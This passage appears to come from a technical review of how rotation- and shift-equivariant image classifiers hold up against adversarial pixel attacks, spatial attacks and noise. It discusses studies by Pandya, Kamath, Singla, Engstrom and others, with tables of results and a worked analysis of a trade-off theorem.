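An attack that changes a single pixel needs no gradients, so gradient masking is less of a concern. Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, used such an attack to imitate telescope detector faults. Galaxies have no natural upright position, so they suit networks with built-in rotation symmetry. The dataset has 17,736 images in ten classes, and all networks were trained with random rotations and shifts.

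The attack starts with 400 candidate pixel changes for an image and evolves them over 200 generations, looking for one that causes a misclassification. An L-infinity attack, by contrast, may change every pixel but only slightly. Pandya and colleagues applied the evolutionary attack to all 3,542 test images, and it caused the ordinary CNN to misclassify 3.60% of them. The table lists the corresponding percentages for the group networks, where DN adds reflections to the rotations of CN. C1 contains only the identity, so a C1 network has no rotation symmetry.

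| Number of rotations (N) | Rotations only (CN) | With reflections (DN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 16 | 3.15 | – |

C1 is a useful control of a kind that Wang and colleagues' study lacked. It has the same group-convolution code as the equivariant networks but none of the symmetry, and it was exactly as vulnerable as the ordinary CNN. The symmetry therefore probably caused the halved rate for C2, C4 and D2. The abstract's claim that all the group networks were less susceptible than the CNN is wrong for C1.

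Networks with more symmetry were not better protected, as the failure rate rose from 1.90% for C4 to 3.15% for C16. The difference between C16 and the ordinary CNN is about 16 images, which could easily be chance. Pandya and colleagues could not run the attack on D16, their most accurate network, because the attack took too much computation.

The attack failed on over 96% of the images even against the ordinary CNN, so this is a much milder test than PGD. Its success rates are lower bounds on each network's vulnerability, since a random search may miss pixels where a change would cause an error. Pandya and colleagues claim only that harmful single-pixel changes were sparser and harder to find in the equivariant networks.

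The same study tested random noise, where the gaps between networks were much larger. With noise at 50% of the image's total signal, the D16 network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 89.7% and the CNN's from 84.8% to 66.4%. At 75%, the D4 network scored 65.5% and the CNN 16.1%. These are average-case results, because the noise was not chosen to fool a particular network. The C1 network also beat the CNN on the original images and with 25% noise, so part of the equivariant networks' advantage must come from implementation differences other than symmetry.

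### Transferred and mirrored attacks

*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) tests a rotation-equivariant classifier for quantum computers on images altered with FGSM and PGD to fool ordinary models. It considers two remedies, adversarial training and a change of architecture. Adversarial training on examples from a simple classifier helped against attacks from that classifier and from a small dense network, but much less against those from a CNN or a residual network. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Built-in rotation symmetry evidently left this model vulnerable, and the benefit of adversarial training depended on which features the attack exploited.

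A network's lack of mirror symmetry can also make an attack less effective. In *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Lindqvist (2022) attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, which cut its accuracy from 77.26% to 0.00%. Mirroring the attacked images before classifying them raised accuracy to 73.24%. The network processes an image and its mirror image differently, so noise designed for one often has little effect on the other. A network with exact mirror symmetry would gain nothing from mirroring, because it would give the mirrored image the same wrong label.

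The defence worked so well because the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knows about it can treat the mirroring as part of the network and optimise against the two together, as Xiao and colleagues did with a blur. For informed attackers, Lindqvist classifies four versions of the image (original, mirrored, brightness-inverted, and mirrored with inverted brightness) and accepts a label on which two of them agree. The reported accuracy is again close to normal. Lindqvist attributes this to the network's conflicting outputs, which mislead the attack's optimisation. That sounds a lot like masked gradients.

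*Robust Perception through Equivariance* tries to restore equivariance in attacked images at test time, partly because Kamath and colleagues found that training for equivariance reduces adversarial robustness.

### What max pooling throws away

The invariant step at the end of a G-CNN creates a different opening for an attacker. Max pooling over orientations keeps one number per filter, so the responses 3, 1, 0, 2 and 3, 0, 0, 0 both become 3, although no rotation turns one into the other. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, replace it with a layer that discards only the rotation. For a filter's responses Θ, the layer computes

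T(g₁, g₂) = Σ_g Θ(g) Θ(gg₁) Θ(gg₂)

for every pair of rotations g₁ and g₂. Rotating the image only reorders the terms of the sum, so T is invariant. It is also *complete*, except in rare degenerate cases: two sets of responses give the same T only if one is a rotated version of the other. In the example, when g₁ and g₂ are both the identity, T is the sum of the cubes, which is 36 for the first set and 27 for the second.

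To test this, Sanborn and Miolane took 100 MNIST digits as targets. They started from random images and optimised them until the network's features just before the classifier matched those of a target. With max pooling, for every target they found images that looked nothing like the digit. With the new layer, every optimised image turned into the target digit or a rotated copy of it. Accuracy also rose, from 95.23% to 96.53% for a C8 network with a similar number of parameters, while the number of values per filter grew from 8 to 36.

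The test sets no limit on how far pixels may change, so it doesn't measure resistance to small changes. Completeness doesn't provide that resistance. Because T multiplies three responses, a 10% increase in all of them raises T by 33%.

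## Does more rotation invariance cost robustness to pixel changes?

Some researchers argue that the more reliably a network handles rotations, the more easily small pixel changes fool it, and vice versa. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues reported this trade-off for ordinary and p4 networks in *You can't have it all* (2020) and extended the work in *Can we have it all?* (2021). Singla, Ge and colleagues proved a related result for shifts in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021). These results do not establish that building rotation symmetry into a network must weaken its resistance to pixel attacks, because Kamath and colleagues' experiments changed the training rather than the symmetry of the architecture, and neither theorem rules out classifiers that resist both kinds of change.

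### Training on wider rotations

Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary CNNs and p4 versions of them on randomly rotated images, with the maximum rotation in either direction set at 0, 30, 60 and so on up to 180 degrees. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. For the two CIFAR datasets, they used VGG16 (a standard 16-layer CNN) and an 18-layer residual network. Both versions of the paper test only ordinary and p4 networks, though the 2020 version cites several other equivariant designs.

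They measured robustness to rotation by the *rate of invariance*, the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after a random rotation. This is an average-case measure, and it counts an unchanged label as a success even if the label is wrong. For pixel changes, they ran PGD on unrotated images and again counted the labels that stayed the same. The trade-off they report is therefore between average-case robustness to rotation and worst-case robustness to pixel changes. Worst-case robustness to rotation could behave differently, since it can be far below the average, as it was when Gandikota and colleagues tested rotations over the full 360°.

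In both architectures, training on a wider range of rotations made predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD. After the ordinary VGG16 was trained on the full range of rotations, PGD with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, changed more than half of its CIFAR-10 predictions. On MNIST, the ordinary CNN's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20% as the training range grew from 0 to 180 degrees. Training on random shifts, alone or combined with rotations, had the same effect.

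The supplement to *Can we have it all?* adds a second kind of evidence, using DeepFool to estimate how far each test image is from the nearest image that the network labels differently, in L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). For the ordinary MNIST network, the average distance fell from about 5 to below 4 as the training rotations widened. It also fell for the p4 networks and on both CIFAR datasets.

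The 65% on MNIST looks high for a network without adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an MNIST network on most digits with a single FGSM step and smaller pixel changes. Kamath and colleagues say they normalised their data, so their limit of 0.3 may be a smaller change on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That would not undermine the trend, but it makes the individual figures hard to compare with other studies.

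### Augmentation or architecture?

These experiments don't isolate the effect of built-in symmetry. The p4 network for MNIST has four p4 convolutions, pools over small spatial windows and ends in two dense layers. This design doesn't guarantee an invariant output, so even a quarter turn can change the label the network predicts, and it has to learn invariance from rotated training images much as an ordinary CNN does. Training on quarter turns would neither help nor hurt a p4 network whose output was exactly invariant.

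The two MNIST networks also differ in size. They have the same number of filters in each layer, but each p4 filter produces four feature maps and, after the first layer, has four times as many weights. Even a direct comparison would therefore mix the effects of symmetry and size. Kamath and colleagues compare different ranges of rotation within each architecture, so their curves show that rotation augmentation reduces robustness to pixel changes.

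Wang and colleagues claim the opposite, that equivariant layers improve robustness to FGSM and PGD, but they compared architectures rather than ranges of training rotation. Both findings could be true, since shared filters might help against pixel attacks while augmentation hurts. However, the evidence that shared filters help is weak because Wang and colleagues did not rule out masked gradients.

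### Training for both at once

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether training for robustness to pixel changes reduces rotation invariance. They trained ordinary networks on PGD examples with increasing budgets. As the budget grew, the networks became more robust to PGD, but their rate of invariance under random rotations and shifts fell on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The same happened with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses a weighted penalty to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness. None of these networks was rotation-equivariant.

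Training in two stages does not make a network robust to both rotations and pixel changes, because the second stage erases the robustness gained in the first. Kamath and colleagues therefore proposed a curriculum, CuSP, which applies a random rotation and then a PGD attack to each training image and increases the strength of both during training. In one version, training starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees and a PGD budget of 2/255, then uses 150 degrees and 4/255, and finally 180 degrees and 8/255. The difficulty rises whenever the learning rate drops, first at epoch 75 of 120, so most of the training uses the mildest setting.

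The table gives results, in per cent, for the ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The PGD budget is 8/255, and the last column gives accuracy after one random rotation of up to 180 degrees.

| Training | Under PGD | Original images | Randomly rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 92.89 | 33.99 |
| Rotations | 0.00 | 85.00 | 83.78 |
| PGD | 44.88 | 80.08 | 33.07 |
| PGD, then rotations | 0.00 | 85.46 | 83.99 |
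| Rotations, then PGD | 45.80 | 81.03 | 33.19 |
| PGD and rotations together | 32.79 | 54.60 | 53.69 |
| Curriculum | 36.01 | 64.96 | 61.41 |
| Rotations, then curriculum | 37.16 | 66.58 | 63.04 |

The first two rows show that rotation training could reduce robustness by almost nothing at the standard perturbation limit, because a network without adversarial training fails under PGD at 8/255 whether or not it was trained on rotated images. The reduction appears only at much smaller limits.

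PGD training lowered accuracy on rotated images by only 0.9 points, compared with almost 13 points on the original images. The PGD-trained network also kept a larger share of its upright accuracy when the images were rotated (41%) than the network trained without PGD (37%). This is consistent with the fall in the rate of invariance, which measures how often the predicted label stays the same rather than how often it is correct, but it makes the trade-off look less serious.

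Adding rotations to PGD training lowered accuracy under attack from 44.88% to 32.79%, the clearest sign of a conflict. A similar gap remained under a stronger attack, with two comparable networks scoring 43.3% and 32.7% after 100 PGD steps instead of 10. But accuracy on the original images fell further, from 80.08% to 54.60%, and PGD was no more successful against the images that the network trained with rotations got right. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the one trained without rotations still got about 56% right under attack, and the one trained with them got 60%. For the 18-layer residual network, the shares were 57% and 58%.

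With TRADES, however, adding rotations lowered the surviving share from 59% to 48% for VGG16 and from 62% to 53% for the residual network. TRADES uses a fixed weight to balance accuracy against robustness, and adding rotations may have shifted that balance towards accuracy. Rotation training can therefore reduce robustness by more than the general loss of accuracy explains, though how much depends on the method.

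The curriculum recovered part of the loss. It raised accuracy by about 3 points under PGD, 10 on original images and 8 on rotated images, compared with training on rotations and PGD at full strength from the start. Most of the gain on original and rotated images came from starting with a small PGD budget. Accuracy on the original images was 62.17% when rotations stayed at 180 degrees and the budget grew, and 58.08% when the budget stayed at 8/255 and the rotations widened. Kamath and colleagues describe the curriculum as close to *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other method they tried is clearly better on both measures.

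The curriculum experiments used only ordinary CNNs. An ordinary network has to learn each object in every orientation while also learning to withstand PGD, and the low accuracy on original images suggests that this was too much for VGG16. A p4 network with an invariant output would only have to learn rotations within a 90-degree range, so it might lose less accuracy on original images. Running the curriculum on such a network would directly test whether built-in symmetry eases the conflict between rotation and pixel robustness.

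### A theorem about a fixed centre

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple statistical model. Each "image" has a centre value x₀ and d other values, and its label y is +1 or −1. The centre value equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The other values contain a faint pattern c, a string of +1s and −1s. Value t is 2c_t y/√d plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rotation shifts these d values round a cycle and leaves the centre value unchanged. The pattern comes from a cyclic code, chosen so that any two of the pattern's rotated versions differ in at least 3/8 of their positions.

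With d = 784, each mean is only 0.07 from zero, so a single value is almost useless for predicting the label. But adding all 784 values, each multiplied by its sign in c, gives a total whose mean is two standard deviations from zero. The sign of that total matches the label 97.7% of the time. Rotating the image misaligns its values with the signs in c, which makes the total a worse predictor. According to Kamath and colleagues, when p is close to 1/2, the best classifier for unrotated images gets at most 85% of rotated ones right. Their proof understates the variance of the total, and the correct limit is about 69%, which strengthens their conclusion. In this model, a classifier that exceeds that limit on rotated images must therefore lose some accuracy on unrotated ones.

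The adversary may change each value by up to 4/√d, or 0.14 when d = 784. This is twice the size of the faint means, so the adversary can replace one class's pattern with the other's, in any orientation. The change is far too small to flip the centre value.

Let S be the accuracy on randomly rotated images and A the accuracy under the worst pixel attack. Suppose the classifier labels a rotated image correctly with probability a when the centre value matches the label, and with probability b when it doesn't. Then

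S = pa + (1 − p)b.

After the adversary swaps the patterns, the image looks like a rotated image of the other class, but its centre value has not changed. The chance of a correct label is now p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a), and A cannot be higher than that. It follows that

1 − A ≥ pb + (1 − p)a ≥ ((1 − p)/p) S,

where the second step uses the fact that p is at least 1/2. Writing A as 1 − η turns this into the theorem:

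S ≤ ηp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, no classifier in this model can have an adversarial accuracy above 95%. Kamath and colleagues point out that the adversary's budget is large enough to imitate any rotation, so A cannot exceed S. The factor p/(1 − p) is 19, and replacing S with A in the inequality gives 1 − A ≥ A/19, so A is at most 0.95. The inequality would limit a classifier with an adversarial accuracy of 99% to at most 19% accuracy on rotated images, but that severe conflict cannot arise because no classifier in this model reaches 99%.

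A very simple classifier reaches that limit. It outputs the centre value and ignores everything else. Rotations don't move the centre and the adversary can't flip it, so the classifier is right 95% of the time on original, rotated and attacked images alike. Here η is 0.05 and the theorem's limit on S is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, exactly what the classifier achieves. **The theorem is compatible with high robustness to both rotations and pixel changes.**

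In this model, however, the two accuracies cannot both exceed p, a limit Kamath and colleagues state most clearly in an early version of their proof. To get more than 95% of rotated images right, a classifier has to rely on the faint pattern, which the adversary can swap. Exchanging S and A in the same argument gives 1 − S ≥ A/19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on rotated images has at most 19% adversarial accuracy.

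A modified theorem is meant to show that wider rotations make the conflict worse, but it describes a case that never occurs. In that case, p approaches 1/2 and η approaches 0, which would push the accuracy on rotated images towards 1 − m/d, where m is the size of the smallest rotation. For half turns, m is d/2, so the accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing. But when p is 1/2, adversarial accuracy can't exceed 50% either, so η cannot approach 0.

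How much this matters for photographs depends on how accurate a classifier can be using only features that survive both rotation and pixel noise. In the model, that accuracy is p by assumption, but nobody knows what it is for CIFAR-10. The result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem that spatial robustness need not reduce accuracy, because the theorem concerns ordinary accuracy rather than accuracy under pixel attacks.

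### Shift invariance and mean brightness

Singla and colleagues found a different mechanism, in which requiring invariance brings the two classes closer together. They begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. They require it to give the same label to every shifted copy of an image, where anything shifted off one edge reappears at the opposite edge.

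Over all d shifts of an image, each weight multiplies each pixel value exactly once, so the average weighted sum equals the sum of the weights times the image's mean brightness. If every shifted copy falls on the same side of the threshold, so does this average. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only if every image in one class is brighter on average than every image in the other, and it does best by giving all pixels the same weight.

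Singla and colleagues illustrate the loss of robustness with two images on a grey background, one with a white dot and one with a black dot. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let each image have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the dots are in the same place, the L2 distance between the images is 2, so a linear classifier with no invariance requirement can put its boundary halfway, at a distance of 1 from each. This classifier uses only the pixel with the dot. To fool it, an attacker has to change that pixel by 1, which erases the dot.

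A shift-invariant linear classifier has to use mean brightness, which is 1/784 for the white dot and −1/784 for the black one. Darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by slightly more than 1/784, or about 0.0013, changes its label. The L2 size of this change is about 1/√784, or 0.036, compared with 1 for the unrestricted classifier. For an image with d pixels, the distance is 1/√d, so larger images are easier to attack. The gap is even wider under the L-infinity norm, where the necessary change per pixel falls from 1 to about 0.0013.

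This weakness comes from combining invariance with a linear boundary, since a nonlinear classifier can be shift-invariant without it. For example, a classifier could output "white" if the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values is positive. The white-dot image scores 1 + 0 = 1. An L-infinity attacker with budget ε can lower that to 1 − 2ε, so attacks with a budget below 0.5 fail. This rule is also invariant to quarter turns.

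Training can nevertheless lead a CNN to the fragile solution. Singla and colleagues prove this for a two-layer CNN that averages its features over all positions, in the limit of infinitely many filters. When trained on an image and its negative, this nonlinear network has a linear decision boundary, because it separates the two by mean brightness alone. The corresponding fully connected network, in which every unit reads the whole image, uses the difference between the two images and keeps the larger margin. Singla and colleagues also trained finite CNNs on the two dots. These behaved similarly, and the distance to an adversarial example was close to 1/√d.

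### Shift invariance in real classifiers

On real data, Singla and colleagues compared networks with different degrees of shift invariance. They measured *consistency*, which is how often the predicted label stays the same after a random shift, and attacked the networks with PGD under L-infinity and L2 limits.

The best-controlled test used MNIST and networks with one convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Padding that wraps around the image lets the filters slide further, which makes the network more invariant to shifts. Consistency rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with 28 pixels of padding, and robustness to PGD attacks fell as consistency rose. The number of weights in the filters stayed the same, so it can't explain the result, but padding also changes how many positions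 the network averages over.

Tests on larger networks also suggested that more shift-invariant networks are less robust, but these results are harder to interpret. On SVHN, residual networks were more accurate than fully connected ones on the original images and less accurate under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with a consistency above 75% lost accuracy faster under attack than AlexNet, an older CNN with a consistency of 35%. AlexNet was also the outlier on ImageNet, where it was the least shift-invariant CNN and the most robust. Two vision transformers had lower consistency than two residual networks (84% and 78% against 87% and 88%) and were more robust. However, these networks differ in many other ways, including depth and accuracy. The attack also used only 10 PGD steps and one random start, and masked gradients could affect some architectures more than others.

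Invariance sometimes improved robustness. Singla and colleagues compared a shift-invariant CNN with a fully connected network on two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In the first, each class consisted of 50 random signals at right angles to one another, and the CNN was less robust. Its average L2 distance to an adversarial example was 0.033, against 0.113 for the fully connected network. In the second, one class consisted of sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies, and the other of sine and cosine waves with even frequencies. The CNN was more robust on this dataset, with an average distance of 0.272 against 0.129.

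The results differ because shifting random signals gives the invariant network many new directions to handle, while shifting sine waves adds none. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, both already in the class. Some shifted copies of a random signal come close to the other class. In another experiment, with a fully connected network, Singla and colleagues found that the width of the gap between classes predicted robustness better than the number of directions did. They call their conclusions from these datasets tentative.

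### From shifts to rotations

Part of the argument about linear classifiers also applies to quarter turns, but the loss of robustness is much smaller. A linear classifier that is invariant to quarter turns must give the same weight to any four pixels that the turns exchange. It can still use the difference in brightness between the centre and the edges, or any other pattern with fourfold symmetry, whereas a shift-invariant classifier can use only mean brightness.

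When the white and black dots from the earlier example are at the same off-centre pixel, the best classifier invariant to quarter turns spreads its weight equally over that pixel and the three others that quarter turns move it to. The distance from each image to the boundary falls from 1 to 1/√4 = 0.5. If a larger group of rotations moves the dot exactly onto N separate pixels, the distance is 1/√N, or 0.25 for 16 rotations. This distance doesn't shrink as the image grows. A dot at the exact centre of an image with an odd number of pixels per side stays in place under quarter turns, so invariance to them doesn't reduce the distance.

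In this linear setting, making a shift-invariant classifier invariant to quarter turns as well doesn't reduce its robustness, because such a classifier already relies only on mean brightness, which quarter turns don't change. The usual alternative to a G-CNN is an ordinary CNN, which is already roughly shift-invariant. Singla and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to ask whether convolution and average pooling make classifiers fragile, but it gives little reason to expect a p4 network to be more fragile than a comparable CNN. Trained networks are not linear, so an experiment could still find a difference.

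### Spatial attacks on adversarially trained networks

Kamath and colleagues used random rotations to measure the effect of adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues had already tested adversarial training on ordinary CNNs with worst-case rotations and shifts. The table gives percentage accuracy under grid searches over shifts alone, rotations alone, and both together.

| Dataset and training | Original images | Shifts | Rotations | Both |
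|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial | 98.65 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial | 80.21 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered worst-case accuracy under shifts by more than 55 points but raised accuracy under rotations by one point. This fits Singla and colleagues' finding that shift invariance and pixel robustness conflict, and it gives no sign of a similar conflict for rotation invariance. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy under rotations by about 4 points, but it lowered accuracy on the original images by 12 points and slightly raised accuracy under the combined grid.

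Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are "largely orthogonal", meaning that you can infer little about one from a gain in the other. This fits their CIFAR-10 results well, but the MNIST result looks more like a trade-off. Training against pixel changes did not usefully protect against combined rotations and shifts on either dataset.

In experiments that added PGD perturbations to rotated and shifted images, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Suppose PGD alone fools a network on 20% of images and a spatial attack alone fools it on 30%. If the two sets of images were independent, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of images would survive both attacks. If the losses simply add, only 50% survive. Accuracy can fall this far because the combined attack also fools the network on images that neither attack fools alone. A rotation can shrink the margin without changing the predicted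 label, and a smaller PGD perturbation is then enough to change it. A classifier facing an adversary who isn't limited to one kind of attack therefore needs both kinds of robustness on the same images, and testing them separately can overstate how safe it is.

### Training against several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried to train networks that withstand several types of attack, including spatial changes and pixel changes limited by different measures of size. They proved that a trade-off between robustness to different types must exist in a simple statistical setting, and their experiments showed similar trade-offs. According to Kamath and colleagues, these included one between robustness to L-infinity attacks and robustness to adversarial rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Because an adversary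 chose the rotations and shifts, this is better evidence than Kamath and colleagues' own that the two kinds of *worst-case* robustness conflict.

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks to minimise either the average loss over all the attacks on an image or the loss under the worst attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares another training method with theirs, using only pixel attacks. On CIFAR-10, one attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 and the other could change all the values by a total of up to 2000/255. The paper stresses that results depend on restarting the attacks several times and using a broad set of them. A measured trade-off can therefore depend partly on which attacks a study uses and how many times it restarts them.

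Training against smooth distortions may not protect against pixel noise either. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that adversarial training on smooth elastic deformations transfers poorly to some other attacks and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them. Its experiments covered several attack strengths on larger images, whereas earlier studies, including Tramèr and Boneh's, used one strength per attack and low-resolution data. The conflict is therefore less likely to be specific to small images or a single attack strength. But it again arises from what the networks trained on, so it doesn't show that a symmetry built into the layers would have the same effect.
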